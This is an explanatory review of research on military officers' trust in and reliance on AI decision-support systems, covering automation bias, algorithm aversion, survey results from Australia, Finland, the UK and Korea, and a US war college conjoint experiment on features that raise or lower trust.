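# Military officers' trust in AI decision support: what surveys and experiments show

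## Trust, reliance and the ways officers can misjudge machine advice

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person an identification, target, assessment or plan to accept or reject. Armed forces have begun to use these systems in command posts and headquarters. An officer still makes the decision, so the software's value depends partly on how well the officer can judge when to follow its advice.

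Researchers have studied officers' trust in machine advice through surveys, experiments and wargames with cadets, war college students and serving personnel. There are three competing interpretations of the results. The first is that officers refuse on principle to hand decisions to machines. The second is that they defer to machines too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. The third is that officers have no general attitude to machine advice, and their trust varies with their rank, their service and the task.

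### What the software gives an officer

What an AI decision support system tells officers depends on their post. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives examples from several levels of command. A tactical air defender gets a report of airborne objects that might be threats and the friendly units able to intercept them. The officer who directs artillery and missile fire for an army corps gets likely threats, an order of priority for engaging them and suggestions about which units should do it. A logistics planner sees which units will soon run short of ammunition, with options for resupply. A combatant commander, the general or admiral who heads one of the major US joint commands, gets unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour, an assessment of the risks and suggestions for deterring or reducing them.

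One system can affect a series of decisions. US air planners work on a 72-hour cycle in which they rank targets, match weapons to targets and aircraft to weapons, assign crews and tankers, and write the order for a day's flying. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would do much of the scheduling and drafting, but they say it cannot replace the planners' judgement about how to fly the missions. Adoption is further along in targeting. By early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for Maven Smart System, a targeting system that US forces reportedly used in the war against Iran.

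These kinds of advice differ in whether anyone can check them. An experimenter can score an officer's identification of an aircraft because the aircraft is either friendly or hostile. Predictions of an enemy's intentions are harder to check. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns commanders that predictions about human interaction lack the accurate models and directly observed data that support predictions from physical laws, and that some uncertainty about what an enemy will do always remains. Researchers who study planning also have no correct answer against which to score a course of action, meaning one complete option for carrying out a military task, so they must rely on other evidence, such as whether officers questioned or changed the plan.

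### Trust is a belief, reliance is an act

Trust, as surveys can measure it, is the belief that a system will perform as expected. Reliance is acting on the system's advice, whether or not one claims to trust it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still uses, describes how trust can lead to reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude of trust, which shapes the intention to use the system, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

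Surveys about AI measure trust, so researchers have to watch people make decisions to learn about reliance. A colonel who says in a survey that he distrusts targeting software might still approve most of its suggestions late at night, with a long queue to review.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short of it. An officer who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has what they call poor resolution, even if her trust happens to suit one of the two. Trust can also be specific to one function of a system. An officer might have good reason to believe a system's vehicle identifications and to doubt its forecasts.

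Most laboratory work on reliance uses the judge-advisor framework, which comes from research on human advice. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it, a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. The better versions ask for the judge's own answer first, so that experimenters can distinguish people who followed the machine from people who already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the judge's first answer matches the advice still reveal nothing about reliance, so experimenters can measure it only when the two differ.

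The rate at which people accept advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right in two cases out of three and a person who follows it in two cases out of three. At that same acceptance rate, the pair's accuracy can range from 33.3%, if the person overrides the system only where it is right, to 100%, if the person overrides it exactly where it is wrong.

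### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine, and it produces two kinds of error. Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission, as when an air defender fires on an airliner because the display labels it hostile. She makes an error of omission if a missile shows plainly on the radar and she does nothing because no alarm sounded. Lee and See describe a civilian failure to act, in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

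*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research from several fields and found automation bias fairly robust across them. Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed using software that gives alerts about unsafe prescriptions. Correct software cut their errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did without software. Because people also miss errors unaided, only a condition without the software can show how many of the misses it caused.

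Experience gives only limited protection against wrong machine advice. In a study summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers planted those errors, so the exact figures do not carry over to a hospital, let alone to a command post, but the study is evidence against assuming that seniority alone protects a person.

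A machine's good record can lead people to rely on it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a paper built around an experiment with West Point cadets, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that found more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people also become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Both conditions could plausibly occur in a busy headquarters with a good system.

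Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, which is rejecting machine advice that deserves to be followed or preferring the same advice from a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one cause in five studies. In the first, 361 participants at a university laboratory played admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. Some saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and then saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

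Dietvorst and colleagues also list explanations that earlier writers offered. Most concern performance, such as the belief that an algorithm cannot learn or take in qualitative information. But some people may think it unethical to let an algorithm make an important decision, and improving the algorithm's accuracy would not address that objection.

### Four outcomes of advice

A system's advice is right or wrong, and the officer follows or rejects it. Kahn and colleagues label the four combinations as follows.

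| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (commission) | Correct rejection |

The table leaves out errors of omission because in those cases the system gave no advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance in which a person can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly. This amounts to staying in the table's "correct use" and "correct rejection" cells.

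The table is useful for counting decisions, but the counts don't fully support its labels. It classifies each decision by its outcome, which the officer could not know at the time. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. A person who keeps their first answer despite correct advice may distrust the algorithm, or may just be confident in that answer.

### When to side with the machine

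Suppose an officer must decide whether an aircraft is hostile or civilian. Alone, she is right 80% of the time. The system is right 90% of the time. There are two possible answers, and the errors are independent, meaning that a case which fools the officer is no more likely than any other to fool the system. Out of all cases:

- both are right in 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72;
- the system is right and the officer wrong in 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18;
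- the officer is right and the system wrong in 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08;
- both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

The officer and the system disagree in 26% of cases. The system is right in about 69% of those, or 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08). If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the officer should follow the system's advice every time they disagree.

If the system is right only 70% of the time and the officer 80%, the system alone is right in 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 of cases and the officer alone in 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. When they disagree, the system is right with probability 0.14/0.38, or about 37%, so the officer should keep her own answer. Under these assumptions, she should side with whichever is more accurate, which is why *Explain To Decide* (2023) treats the relative accuracy of person and machine as essential to judging whether reliance is appropriate.

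Under the four-outcome table, some of this officer's sensible decisions would count as misjudgments. She sensibly defers to the 90% system when they disagree, but it is wrong in 31% of those cases, and each would count as automation bias. She sensibly keeps her own answer when she disagrees with the 70% system, but it is right in 37% of those cases, and each would count as algorithm aversion.

These results assume that the officer's and the system's errors are independent, but they aren't if the same decoy tends to fool both. If both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2%, while the officer's overall accuracy stays at 80% and the system's at 90%, they disagree less often, and the system is right in 86% of those disagreements. When they agree, the shared answer is right 91% of the time, down from 97%.

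How common hostile and civilian aircraft are matters even more. The 69% figure averages over both directions of disagreement. Suppose that only one aircraft in ten is hostile, and that the officer and the system are each as accurate on hostile aircraft as on civilian ones. When the system labels an aircraft hostile and the officer thinks it is civilian, the chance that it is hostile is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.072), or 20%. When the system labels it civilian and the officer thinks it is hostile, the system is right about 95% of the time. An officer who knows that most aircraft are civilian therefore has good reason to trust the system's "civilian" label far more than its "hostile" label when the two disagree.

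### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far a wrongful strike has counted as no worse than a missed target, which few officers would accept. Suppose a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, and let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile. The expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) from striking and *p* from holding fire. Striking is the better choice only when *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means above 90%.

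Suppose again that hostile and civilian aircraft are equally common. If the 90% system labels an aircraft hostile and the officer thinks it is civilian, the probability that it is hostile is 69%. That was high enough for her to defer to the system when the two mistakes were equally bad, but it is well below the 90% she now needs to fire. She should therefore hold fire, although the system is probably right. An experimenter who judged these refusals by their outcomes would record more than two thirds of them as algorithm aversion, because the aircraft was in fact hostile. If only one aircraft in ten is hostile, she should hold fire even when she and the system both judge the target hostile, because the probability is then only 80%.

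The ratio of nine is an illustration, and circumstances can reverse it. For a ship's crew under missile attack, failing to shoot may be a much worse mistake than firing wrongly, so even a low probability of a threat may justify firing. In either situation, an officer who rejects good advice may only be weighing the consequences. Researchers cannot distinguish this from bias by counting rejections. They need a comparison, such as the same advice from a human analyst, the same system with a different record of accuracy, or the same task with no advice at all.

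### What each reading predicts

Principled resistance means refusing to hand a decision to a machine on grounds of responsibility or law, however accurate the machine is. If it governs officers' behaviour, better test results should hardly change their willingness to rely on the machine. They should accept a recommendation from a human analyst and reject the identical one from software. Their resistance should be strongest over decisions to kill and weaker over decisions about fuel and ammunition. An officer who merely demands a great deal of certainty before a strike can look the same, but would accept advice from a machine that was 99% accurate.

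Automation bias predicts the opposite error, that officers will follow wrong advice more often when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person, even when they could have spotted the mistake themselves. It also predicts that they will make fewer such errors without the machine, and that warning them the system is still being tested will make little difference. Kahn and colleagues give reasons to expect this bias especially in officers, who are under pressure to decide fast, are aware of human limits on a high-speed battlefield, and have little technical knowledge of AI. They also give reasons to expect less of it in officers than in civilians, since officers train with military technology and may one day have to trust it with their lives.

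If trust varies with rank, service and task, studies will not find a single level of acceptance. Trust will differ between colonels and cadets and between sailors and soldiers, and the same person will accept a machine's identification but reject its plan. This prediction is looser than the other two because almost any untidy result will seem to fit it. A more informative test is whether the variation follows reliability. Officers whose trust rises with a system's tested accuracy are showing calibrated trust. But if cadets and colonels hold different beliefs about how reliable one system is on one task, they cannot both be well calibrated.

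The readings can also be true of the same officer, who might object to machine targeting on principle in a questionnaire but approve the machine's targets in an exercise. Bias and aversion are also not two ends of a single scale. Kahn and colleagues point out that an officer without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may simply use the system as its designers intended.

### Why armed forces care, and whom researchers have studied

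Armed forces want the speed of AI decision support and rely on a human decision-maker to catch its errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, which would make human oversight a formality. Aversion to machine advice is also a risk, because an officer who ignores a correct warning loses the chance to prevent the harm.

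By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-sponsored political declaration on military AI that calls on them to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

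The studies draw on three groups of people, and each has a drawback. Cadets are easy to recruit and close in age to the civilian students with whom researchers compare them. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are worth studying because West Point supplies many of the US Army's future senior leaders, but cadets have not yet commanded anyone in war. War college students are experienced officers, mostly majors to colonels or their naval equivalents, and future generals and admirals come from their ranks. They have experience of command, but they are selected for these schools and so are not a cross-section of the force. Serving personnel outside the schools include the people most likely to use these systems, but they are harder to reach. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, officers from other services, and officers in mid or late career.

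## What officers say about military AI in attitude surveys

Public research on officers' attitudes to military AI is scarce, and much of it covers topics other than decision support. The two most useful surveys are one of officer cadets in Australia about armed robots and one of staff officers in Finland about AI in command. In both, acceptance depended on how much the machine would decide for itself.

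### Drones and troops under fire

The precursor to these surveys was research on drones. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald published findings on the US personnel who link aircraft with troops on the ground, including the controllers who direct air strikes close to friendly forces. According to a 2024 Modern War Institute article by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, the controllers' preferences varied with the risk of the operation, and they trusted crewed aircraft over drones when ground forces were under fire. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, which reports his conjoint experiment at two US war colleges, Lushenko (2026) counts Macdonald and Schneider's 2019 article among the few studies of soldiers' attitudes to drones.

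These drones have human pilots, so a controller who asked for a crewed jet was choosing between a pilot overhead and a pilot at a distant console. The finding is therefore weak evidence about trust in a machine's judgement, and drone operators disputed it. But it shows why a general question about trust can mislead, since the same controller may be content with a drone on a quiet day and want a crewed aircraft in a firefight.

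The controllers' preference for crewed aircraft doesn't prove they were biased. A badly aimed or late bomb can kill troops who are under fire, so a controller has good reason to demand more of the aircraft then. Whether crewed aircraft deserved the extra trust depends on how well each type performed, which an attitude survey doesn't measure.

### How much autonomy officers accept

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Almost all were between 18 and 24. The army supplied 45% of them, the air force 33% and the navy 22%. The survey asked how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", and it described potentially lethal robots with four levels of autonomy. *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive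 themes* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2021) gives the wording, which in summary runs:

1. A human operator controls every function.
2. Human operators are in control, but the robot can perform some preprogrammed functions independently.
3. The robot uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight.
4. The robot imitates human-level decision-making, creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes.

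Only 3.3% of the trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the first robot, and 6% with the second. Willingness fell sharply at level three, where the robot itself decides how to use force. Only 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with that robot, and far more were uncertain than with the first two.

Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" of cadets would be unwilling to deploy with the fully autonomous robot at level four, but their own figures contradict this. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force, or about 47% when weighted by group size. Similarly, they report that almost 52% of army cadets "expressed discomfort" about level three, but that includes the 16.4% who were unsure. Only 35.4% were unwilling to some degree. In the survey as a whole, cadets were divided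 and often undecided rather than mostly unwilling.

There is some evidence that trust varies with an officer's service. At level three, 14% of army cadets were flatly unwilling to deploy, compared with 9.3% in the air force and 7.8% in the navy. But cadets from all three services had done most of their military training together, so Galliott and Wyatt doubt that service culture alone explains the gap. Perhaps people who choose the navy think differently about machines before they join.

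The Finnish survey is closer to decision support. Turunen and Keinonen (2026), in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, questioned students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. Their 134 respondents came from all branches of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and officers at this level have typically served for ten to fifteen years. They rated their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale and could add written comments, which about 68% did. Three of the statements concerned AI:

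- advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations, including giving orders to soldiers;
- the use of AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring;
- the officer could directly rely on a common operational picture generated by AI. (A common operational picture is a shared display of where forces are and what they are doing.)

In response to the first statement, many officers wrote that AI cannot and should not make decisions for humans, above all decisions about lives, lethal force or legal liability. Some made exceptions, suggesting that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people, or that a machine could issue an order as well as a human when there was practically no alternative action.

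The officers were more open to AI that provided information. Many would trust an AI-generated operational picture if the system had passed enough tests, proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought such a picture would often be better than a human-made one, though they still wanted a person involved in interpreting it. Others said they could not fully trust one yet but might in future. Overall, Turunen and Keinonen found strong support for using AI in demanding military tasks as long as humans stay involved in the decisions.

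Officers' opinions also seem to have changed between the two surveys. In autumn 2025 most responses to the second statement favoured using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that restrictions would only give an adversary the advantage. The two surveys probably reached different classes of students, which could explain the change, as could the progress of AI or the war in Ukraine.

### Performance or responsibility

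The Australian cadets put performance first, whereas officers who resist machines on principle would be expected to worry mainly about responsibility or law. Galliott and Wyatt asked the cadets to rate how important 13 possible risks were to their willingness to deploy with autonomous systems. More than 86% rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as important, and 83% said the same of safety. Fewer rated loss of human control (75.5%) or accountability (59.4%) as important. Of all the risks, cadets were most likely to rate the effect on their service's values as unimportant.

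A cadet might object to losing human control because a human ought to make the decision, or because the robot might do something dangerous. Galliott and Wyatt lean towards the second explanation, since the cadets were less concerned about accountability than about control. These ratings are also limited because cadets never had to trade one concern against another, so someone who rated accuracy as important might still refuse to work with a perfectly accurate robot.

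Cadets also cared most about results when they rated the benefits of autonomous systems. Between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to Australian forces, allied personnel and civilians as an important potential benefit. Only 26.5% rated lower costs as important, although armed forces often promote autonomous systems as a way to save money.

A Finnish survey provides better evidence of principled resistance. Officers were told to assume that the law allowed what each statement described and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. These assumptions should have removed objections based only on current law or on Finland acting alone. Many officers still responded to one statement by writing that a human should always be responsible for lethal force. Others had practical doubts about that statement, such as that present-day AI is not developed enough or that "strictly limited" is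 too vague.

As a group, the Finnish officers objected on principle to a machine that commands soldiers and set practical conditions for a machine that informs them. Their trust is best described as varying with the task, with principled resistance explaining their response to AI command. This conclusion is tentative because Turunen and Keinonen don't report how many officers made each argument in their comments. They also measured each topic with a single question and calculated no correlations, so it's unclear whether the officers who rejected AI orders were the same ones who doubted the AI picture.

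### Studies of other technologies

Some studies cited as evidence about soldiers and AI are about other subjects. The most important example is a British study by Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*. It examined human augmentation, meaning the use of science or technology to take human performance beyond the body's normal physical or psychological capabilities. Lushenko cites it as showing that senior officers at the UK's Joint Services Command and Staff College judge AI by factors largely consistent with those in his American experiment. He takes this as a sign that military attitudes to AI may be similar across countries.

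Miron and colleagues ran nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel online. Participants judged how important and appropriate nine ethical principles, including informed consent, privacy, transparency and respect for international law, were for developing and using human augmentation. Officers might well want transparency and respect for international law from targeting software too, but informed consent, which matters when a technology alters the officer's own body, has no obvious role when software recommends a target. Because the study is about the ethics of augmenting soldiers, it can't show that British officers think about AI as American ones do.

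An earlier pilot study at the same college, *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, was also about human enhancement, specifically the ethics of improving how soldiers' brains perform. It consisted of three workshops for officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel, followed by a larger digital survey.

A South Korean survey covered decision support but not AI. *Assimilation of military group decision support systems in Korea* (Lee and Zo, 2017) surveyed 248 current or former users of the Korean Army's tactical command information system, which includes software that helps a staff make decisions together. Lushenko was probably referring to this study when he wrote in 2024 that scholars had researched Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI. He added that the Australian and Korean research did not specifically address trust.

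Lee and Zo studied what leads an army to absorb such a system into its routine work. They considered features of the technology, the organization and its environment. These factors operated partly through what they call structural appropriation, roughly how users take up a system's features and fit them to their own work. The study has a clear advantage over the Australian and Finnish surveys because its respondents had used a real system. *(The) assimilation of military GDSS*, a related Korean thesis, describes a "vicious cycle of technical barriers" that had troubled the system since its deployment. Someone may avoid such software simply because they are tired of its faults.

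A more recent Korean study, Kim and Lee's (2024) *Exploration and phenomenological analysis of factors influencing technology acceptance*, looked at what affects junior officers' acceptance of military job interviews conducted by AI. In these interviews, the AI assesses the officers instead of giving them advice they could accept or reject.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, asked US Army officers how much AI could help with their tasks. Its report *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* suggests that AI's potential may be greatest in wartime, particularly for gathering information, targeting and keeping track of events under fire. However, the wartime sample from the combat arms consisted of eight infantry officers and two artillery officers, whom SCSP recruited through LinkedIn. People who volunteer for an AI survey there may be unusually interested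 in AI. The officers also rated AI's potential, so their ratings are little evidence of how much they use chatbots or other generative AI now, or whether they check the results.

The table compares the four national samples.

| Country | Respondents | Technology | Is it AI decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2019 | More than 800 cadets and midshipmen | Armed robots at four levels of autonomy | No |
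| Finland, 2023 and 2025 | 134 mid-career officers | AI that gives orders; AI that produces an operational picture | Partly |
| United Kingdom, published 2025 | 43 serving personnel, plus nine focus groups | Human augmentation | No |
| South Korea, published 2017 | 248 current or former users | Group decision software in an army command system | Decision support without AI |

### Do the national samples really differ?

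Only the Australian and Finnish surveys are similar enough to compare, and at first sight the Finns look more enthusiastic. Australian cadets split almost evenly over a robot that decides how to use force, while Finnish officers favoured broad use of AI and by 2025 mostly opposed restricting it to routine tasks. Finland also has a strategic reason for enthusiasm. Its officers pointed out that adversaries, particularly Russia, already use these technologies. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation can't risk a moral superiority that gives its adversary a significant advantage.

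But differences in the questions could explain much of the gap. The Australians were imagining serving in a combat team with an armed robot, while the Finns were mostly considering software in a headquarters. Many Finnish officers objected when asked about a machine that commands soldiers, the question closest to the Australian one. Other differences could also matter. The Finns had served for a decade or more, while the Australians had not yet received their first command. The Australian survey took place before ChatGPT was released, and the Finnish ones came after. Only the Finns were told to assume that the law and their allies permitted the system.

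Surveys of civilians show how much wording can matter. Galliott and Wyatt describe a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and being more effective than remotely operated ones. If wording can change answers that much within one country, a similar gap between two countries may not reflect national character when their surveys asked different questions.

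Surveys of soldiers and civilians are also hard to compare because their questions differ. In a 2019 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 59% of Australians opposed autonomous weapons, while about 47% of cadets were unwilling to deploy with the most autonomous robot. This doesn't necessarily mean that cadets are more accepting than the public, because the poll was about whether such weapons are acceptable at all, and the cadets' survey was about whether they would serve alongside one. A cadet could want a treaty banning these robots and still be willing to deploy with them if ordered.

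Turunen and Keinonen also caution that their results are not directly comparable with the Australian and US ones, but they see agreement that officers want humans involved in decisions and that they trust military AI more when they understand how it works. The first point is well supported in Australia and Finland. The second is harder to test with a questionnaire, because officers may say that an explanation would increase their trust but then ignore one when they get it.

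### What a questionnaire can miss

Respondents may give the answers they think their superiors want. Lushenko expects this pressure to be strong in armed forces, where subordinates follow norms set by their leaders when adopting new technology. In both main surveys, the researchers worked at the institution teaching the respondents or at a university group based there, and the Finns answered through a learning platform. It's hard to know which way this would bias the results. A commander who is keen on AI might encourage officers to sound more trusting, while training in the law of war might encourage them to insist on human control whatever they privately think.

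Fewer than 12% of the Australian cadets rated reducing harm to enemy combatants as an important benefit of autonomous systems. This worried Galliott and Wyatt, who recommended more ethics training. The cadets were apparently not answering to please their ethics instructors, although indifference to the enemy may have been acceptable among their classmates.

Officers who decline to take part are another source of error. In Finland 69% of those invited responded, which is a good rate for a survey. But if 70% of the respondents had agreed with a statement, the true figure among everyone invited could be anywhere from 48%, if all the missing officers disagreed, to 79%, if they all agreed. The missing officers probably weren't that uniform, but those with no interest in AI may have been less inclined to answer.

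Respondents have to imagine the details of hypothetical systems. The 27 Australian trainees who were reluctant to deploy with a robot under complete human control may have pictured something different from the equipment their forces already used. Galliott and Wyatt note that the descriptions of the less autonomous robots would fit remotely operated gun turrets and other systems already in service, and they doubt that these trainees would refuse to join a unit that had them. They think that the wording, and the idea of a robot using lethal force, put some people off. They also suggest that later research ask whether junior officers' views change when AI is used in a command post, for instance to sort incoming signals intelligence for a battalion headquarters. The cadets' answers about robots can't substitute for asking about this kind of decision support.

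Above all, none of these surveys measured reliance, although the Finnish statement used the word "rely". No respondent had to act on a recommendation that was right or wrong, so the surveys can't show whether officers would follow bad advice or reject good advice. Galliott and Wyatt say that a unit is likely to ignore a robot it doesn't trust or leave it behind, but this is a prediction.

Stated attitudes to AI may reveal little about behaviour, as a 2024 Australian experiment illustrates. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that detects, tracks and labels what is on the screen. The software made no significant difference to their choices in fairly simple situations, where they felt confident in what they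 could see. Participants who trusted the labels could have made the same decisions in those scenes as participants who distrusted them, because they had little need for the software. Trust should matter more when the picture is unclear and the officer has to depend on the software.

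## The war college conjoint experiment on features that raise or lower trust

Unlike the Australian survey, a conjoint experiment makes people weigh one feature of a system against another. Respondents rate whole systems whose features vary at random, so an officer might see a very precise, unregulated system and then a less precise one under international rules. The ratings show how far one feature makes up for another.

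Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 with officers at the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. He published the full results in January 2026.

### What the officers read and rated

Every officer read the same opening. It asked them to imagine the US Army using a new military technology with AI in a major war against a peer adversary, meaning an enemy of comparable strength. Nine features of the technology followed, each set at random:

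- **platform:** ground, air or space;
- **purpose:** strikes, or non-lethal work such as intelligence collection, communication relay and protection;
- **precision:** moderate, substantial or maximum;
- **autonomy:** manual operation, "mixed-initiative" operation in which a human keeps some control, or full autonomy;
- **civilian casualties:** from 0–2 upwards, through 20–22 and 200–220;
- **soldiers saved:** also from 0–2 upwards;
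- **contribution to the mission:** low, medium or high;
- **regulation:** none, US or international;
- **another country that uses the technology:** China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia.

Every level of a feature was equally likely to appear. Each officer rated nine systems, one at a time, on a trust scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

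In his 2024 account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports nearly one hundred high-quality responses and over eight hundred ratings. At nine ratings each, that makes about 90 to 99 officers. The main text of the 2026 article doesn't give the number. Lushenko calls the officers a convenience sample that represents neither the US military as a whole nor its army and navy. Most were between 36 and 55, and majors, colonels and their equivalents made up a large share.

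Lushenko checked whether the officers were paying attention by including a test question and by treating a completion time of one to ten minutes as a sign of attentiveness. He also showed the same system before and after the nine main ones, and the two ratings agreed 87% of the time. That is good consistency for a survey, but it doesn't mean the officers deliberated for long, since even ten minutes spread over eleven descriptions is less than a minute each.

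### How the method separates one feature from the rest

An officer who gives a 2 to a fully autonomous strike drone of moderate precision might dislike the autonomy, the strikes or the limited precision, and we can't tell which from that rating alone. But because the features vary at random, across hundreds of ratings fully autonomous systems have much the same mix of other features as mixed-initiative ones. If the two groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, autonomy is the cause.

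Political scientists call this difference the average marginal component effect, a measure that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). In notation adapted from *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), the effect of switching a feature from a baseline level ℓ₀ to another level ℓ is:

AMCE(ℓ₀ → ℓ) = Σₐ π(*a*) × [Ȳ(ℓ, *a*) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, *a*)]

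*a* is one combination of the other eight features, such as a precise, regulated, ground-based system that collects intelligence and kills no civilians. Ȳ(ℓ, *a*) is the average rating that officers would give to that combination with the feature at level ℓ, and Ȳ(ℓ₀, *a*) is the average with the feature at its baseline. The difference in brackets is the effect on trust of switching the feature from ℓ₀ to ℓ in that kind of system. The weight π(*a*) is the share of systems with that combination, and the formula sums the weighted differences over all combinations.

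The systems' features could be combined in thousands of ways, too many to show officers every combination. Because the features were assigned at random, researchers can still estimate the effect of each one by comparing average ratings. The average rating of all systems with a given feature level is called its marginal mean. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes this as how favourably people view profiles with that level, ignoring everything else about them. In Lushenko's data, the marginal mean was 0.68 for mixed-initiative systems and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, so the estimated effect of full autonomy compared with mixed initiative is −0.09.

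Lushenko describes these effects as changes in the "probability" of trust, but his officers gave ratings. An effect of −0.09 therefore means that the average rating fell by 0.09 on the rescaled scale, or about a third of a step. It doesn't show how many officers felt trust or distrust. "Probability" would suit an experiment in which people chose between two options, where −0.09 would mean that nine fewer people in a hundred chose an option with that feature.

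The method also assumes that the systems an officer has already seen don't affect how she rates the next one. But after reading about a system that killed more than a thousand civilians, an officer might find 20 deaths easier to accept. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing the results of later tasks with those of the first.

### Which features mattered

The table gives the main effects from Lushenko, with the final column converting each into steps on the officers' original five-point scale.

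| Feature | Change from baseline | Effect on trust (0–1) | Steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Lowest to highest level | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Precision | Moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Autonomy | Mixed-initiative to full | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Regulation | None to international | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Purpose | Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
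| Purpose | Strikes to protection | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Mission contribution | Medium to high | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Platform | Air to ground or space | No clear effect | – |
| Other country using it | Saudi Arabia to any other | No clear effect | – |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Only the most lethal systems had a reported average below the midpoint of the scale, at 0.47. Several officers said they had weighed civilian deaths against soldiers saved. One distrusted any system that would kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US troops as it killed civilians.

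The size of an effect depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the levels, so these results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision. If that officer's figures reflect the top level, civilian deaths rose from almost none to more than a thousand, while precision rose only from "moderate" to "maximum". The ranking might have been different if the worst system had killed 20 civilians, or if the least precise one had been wrong half the time.

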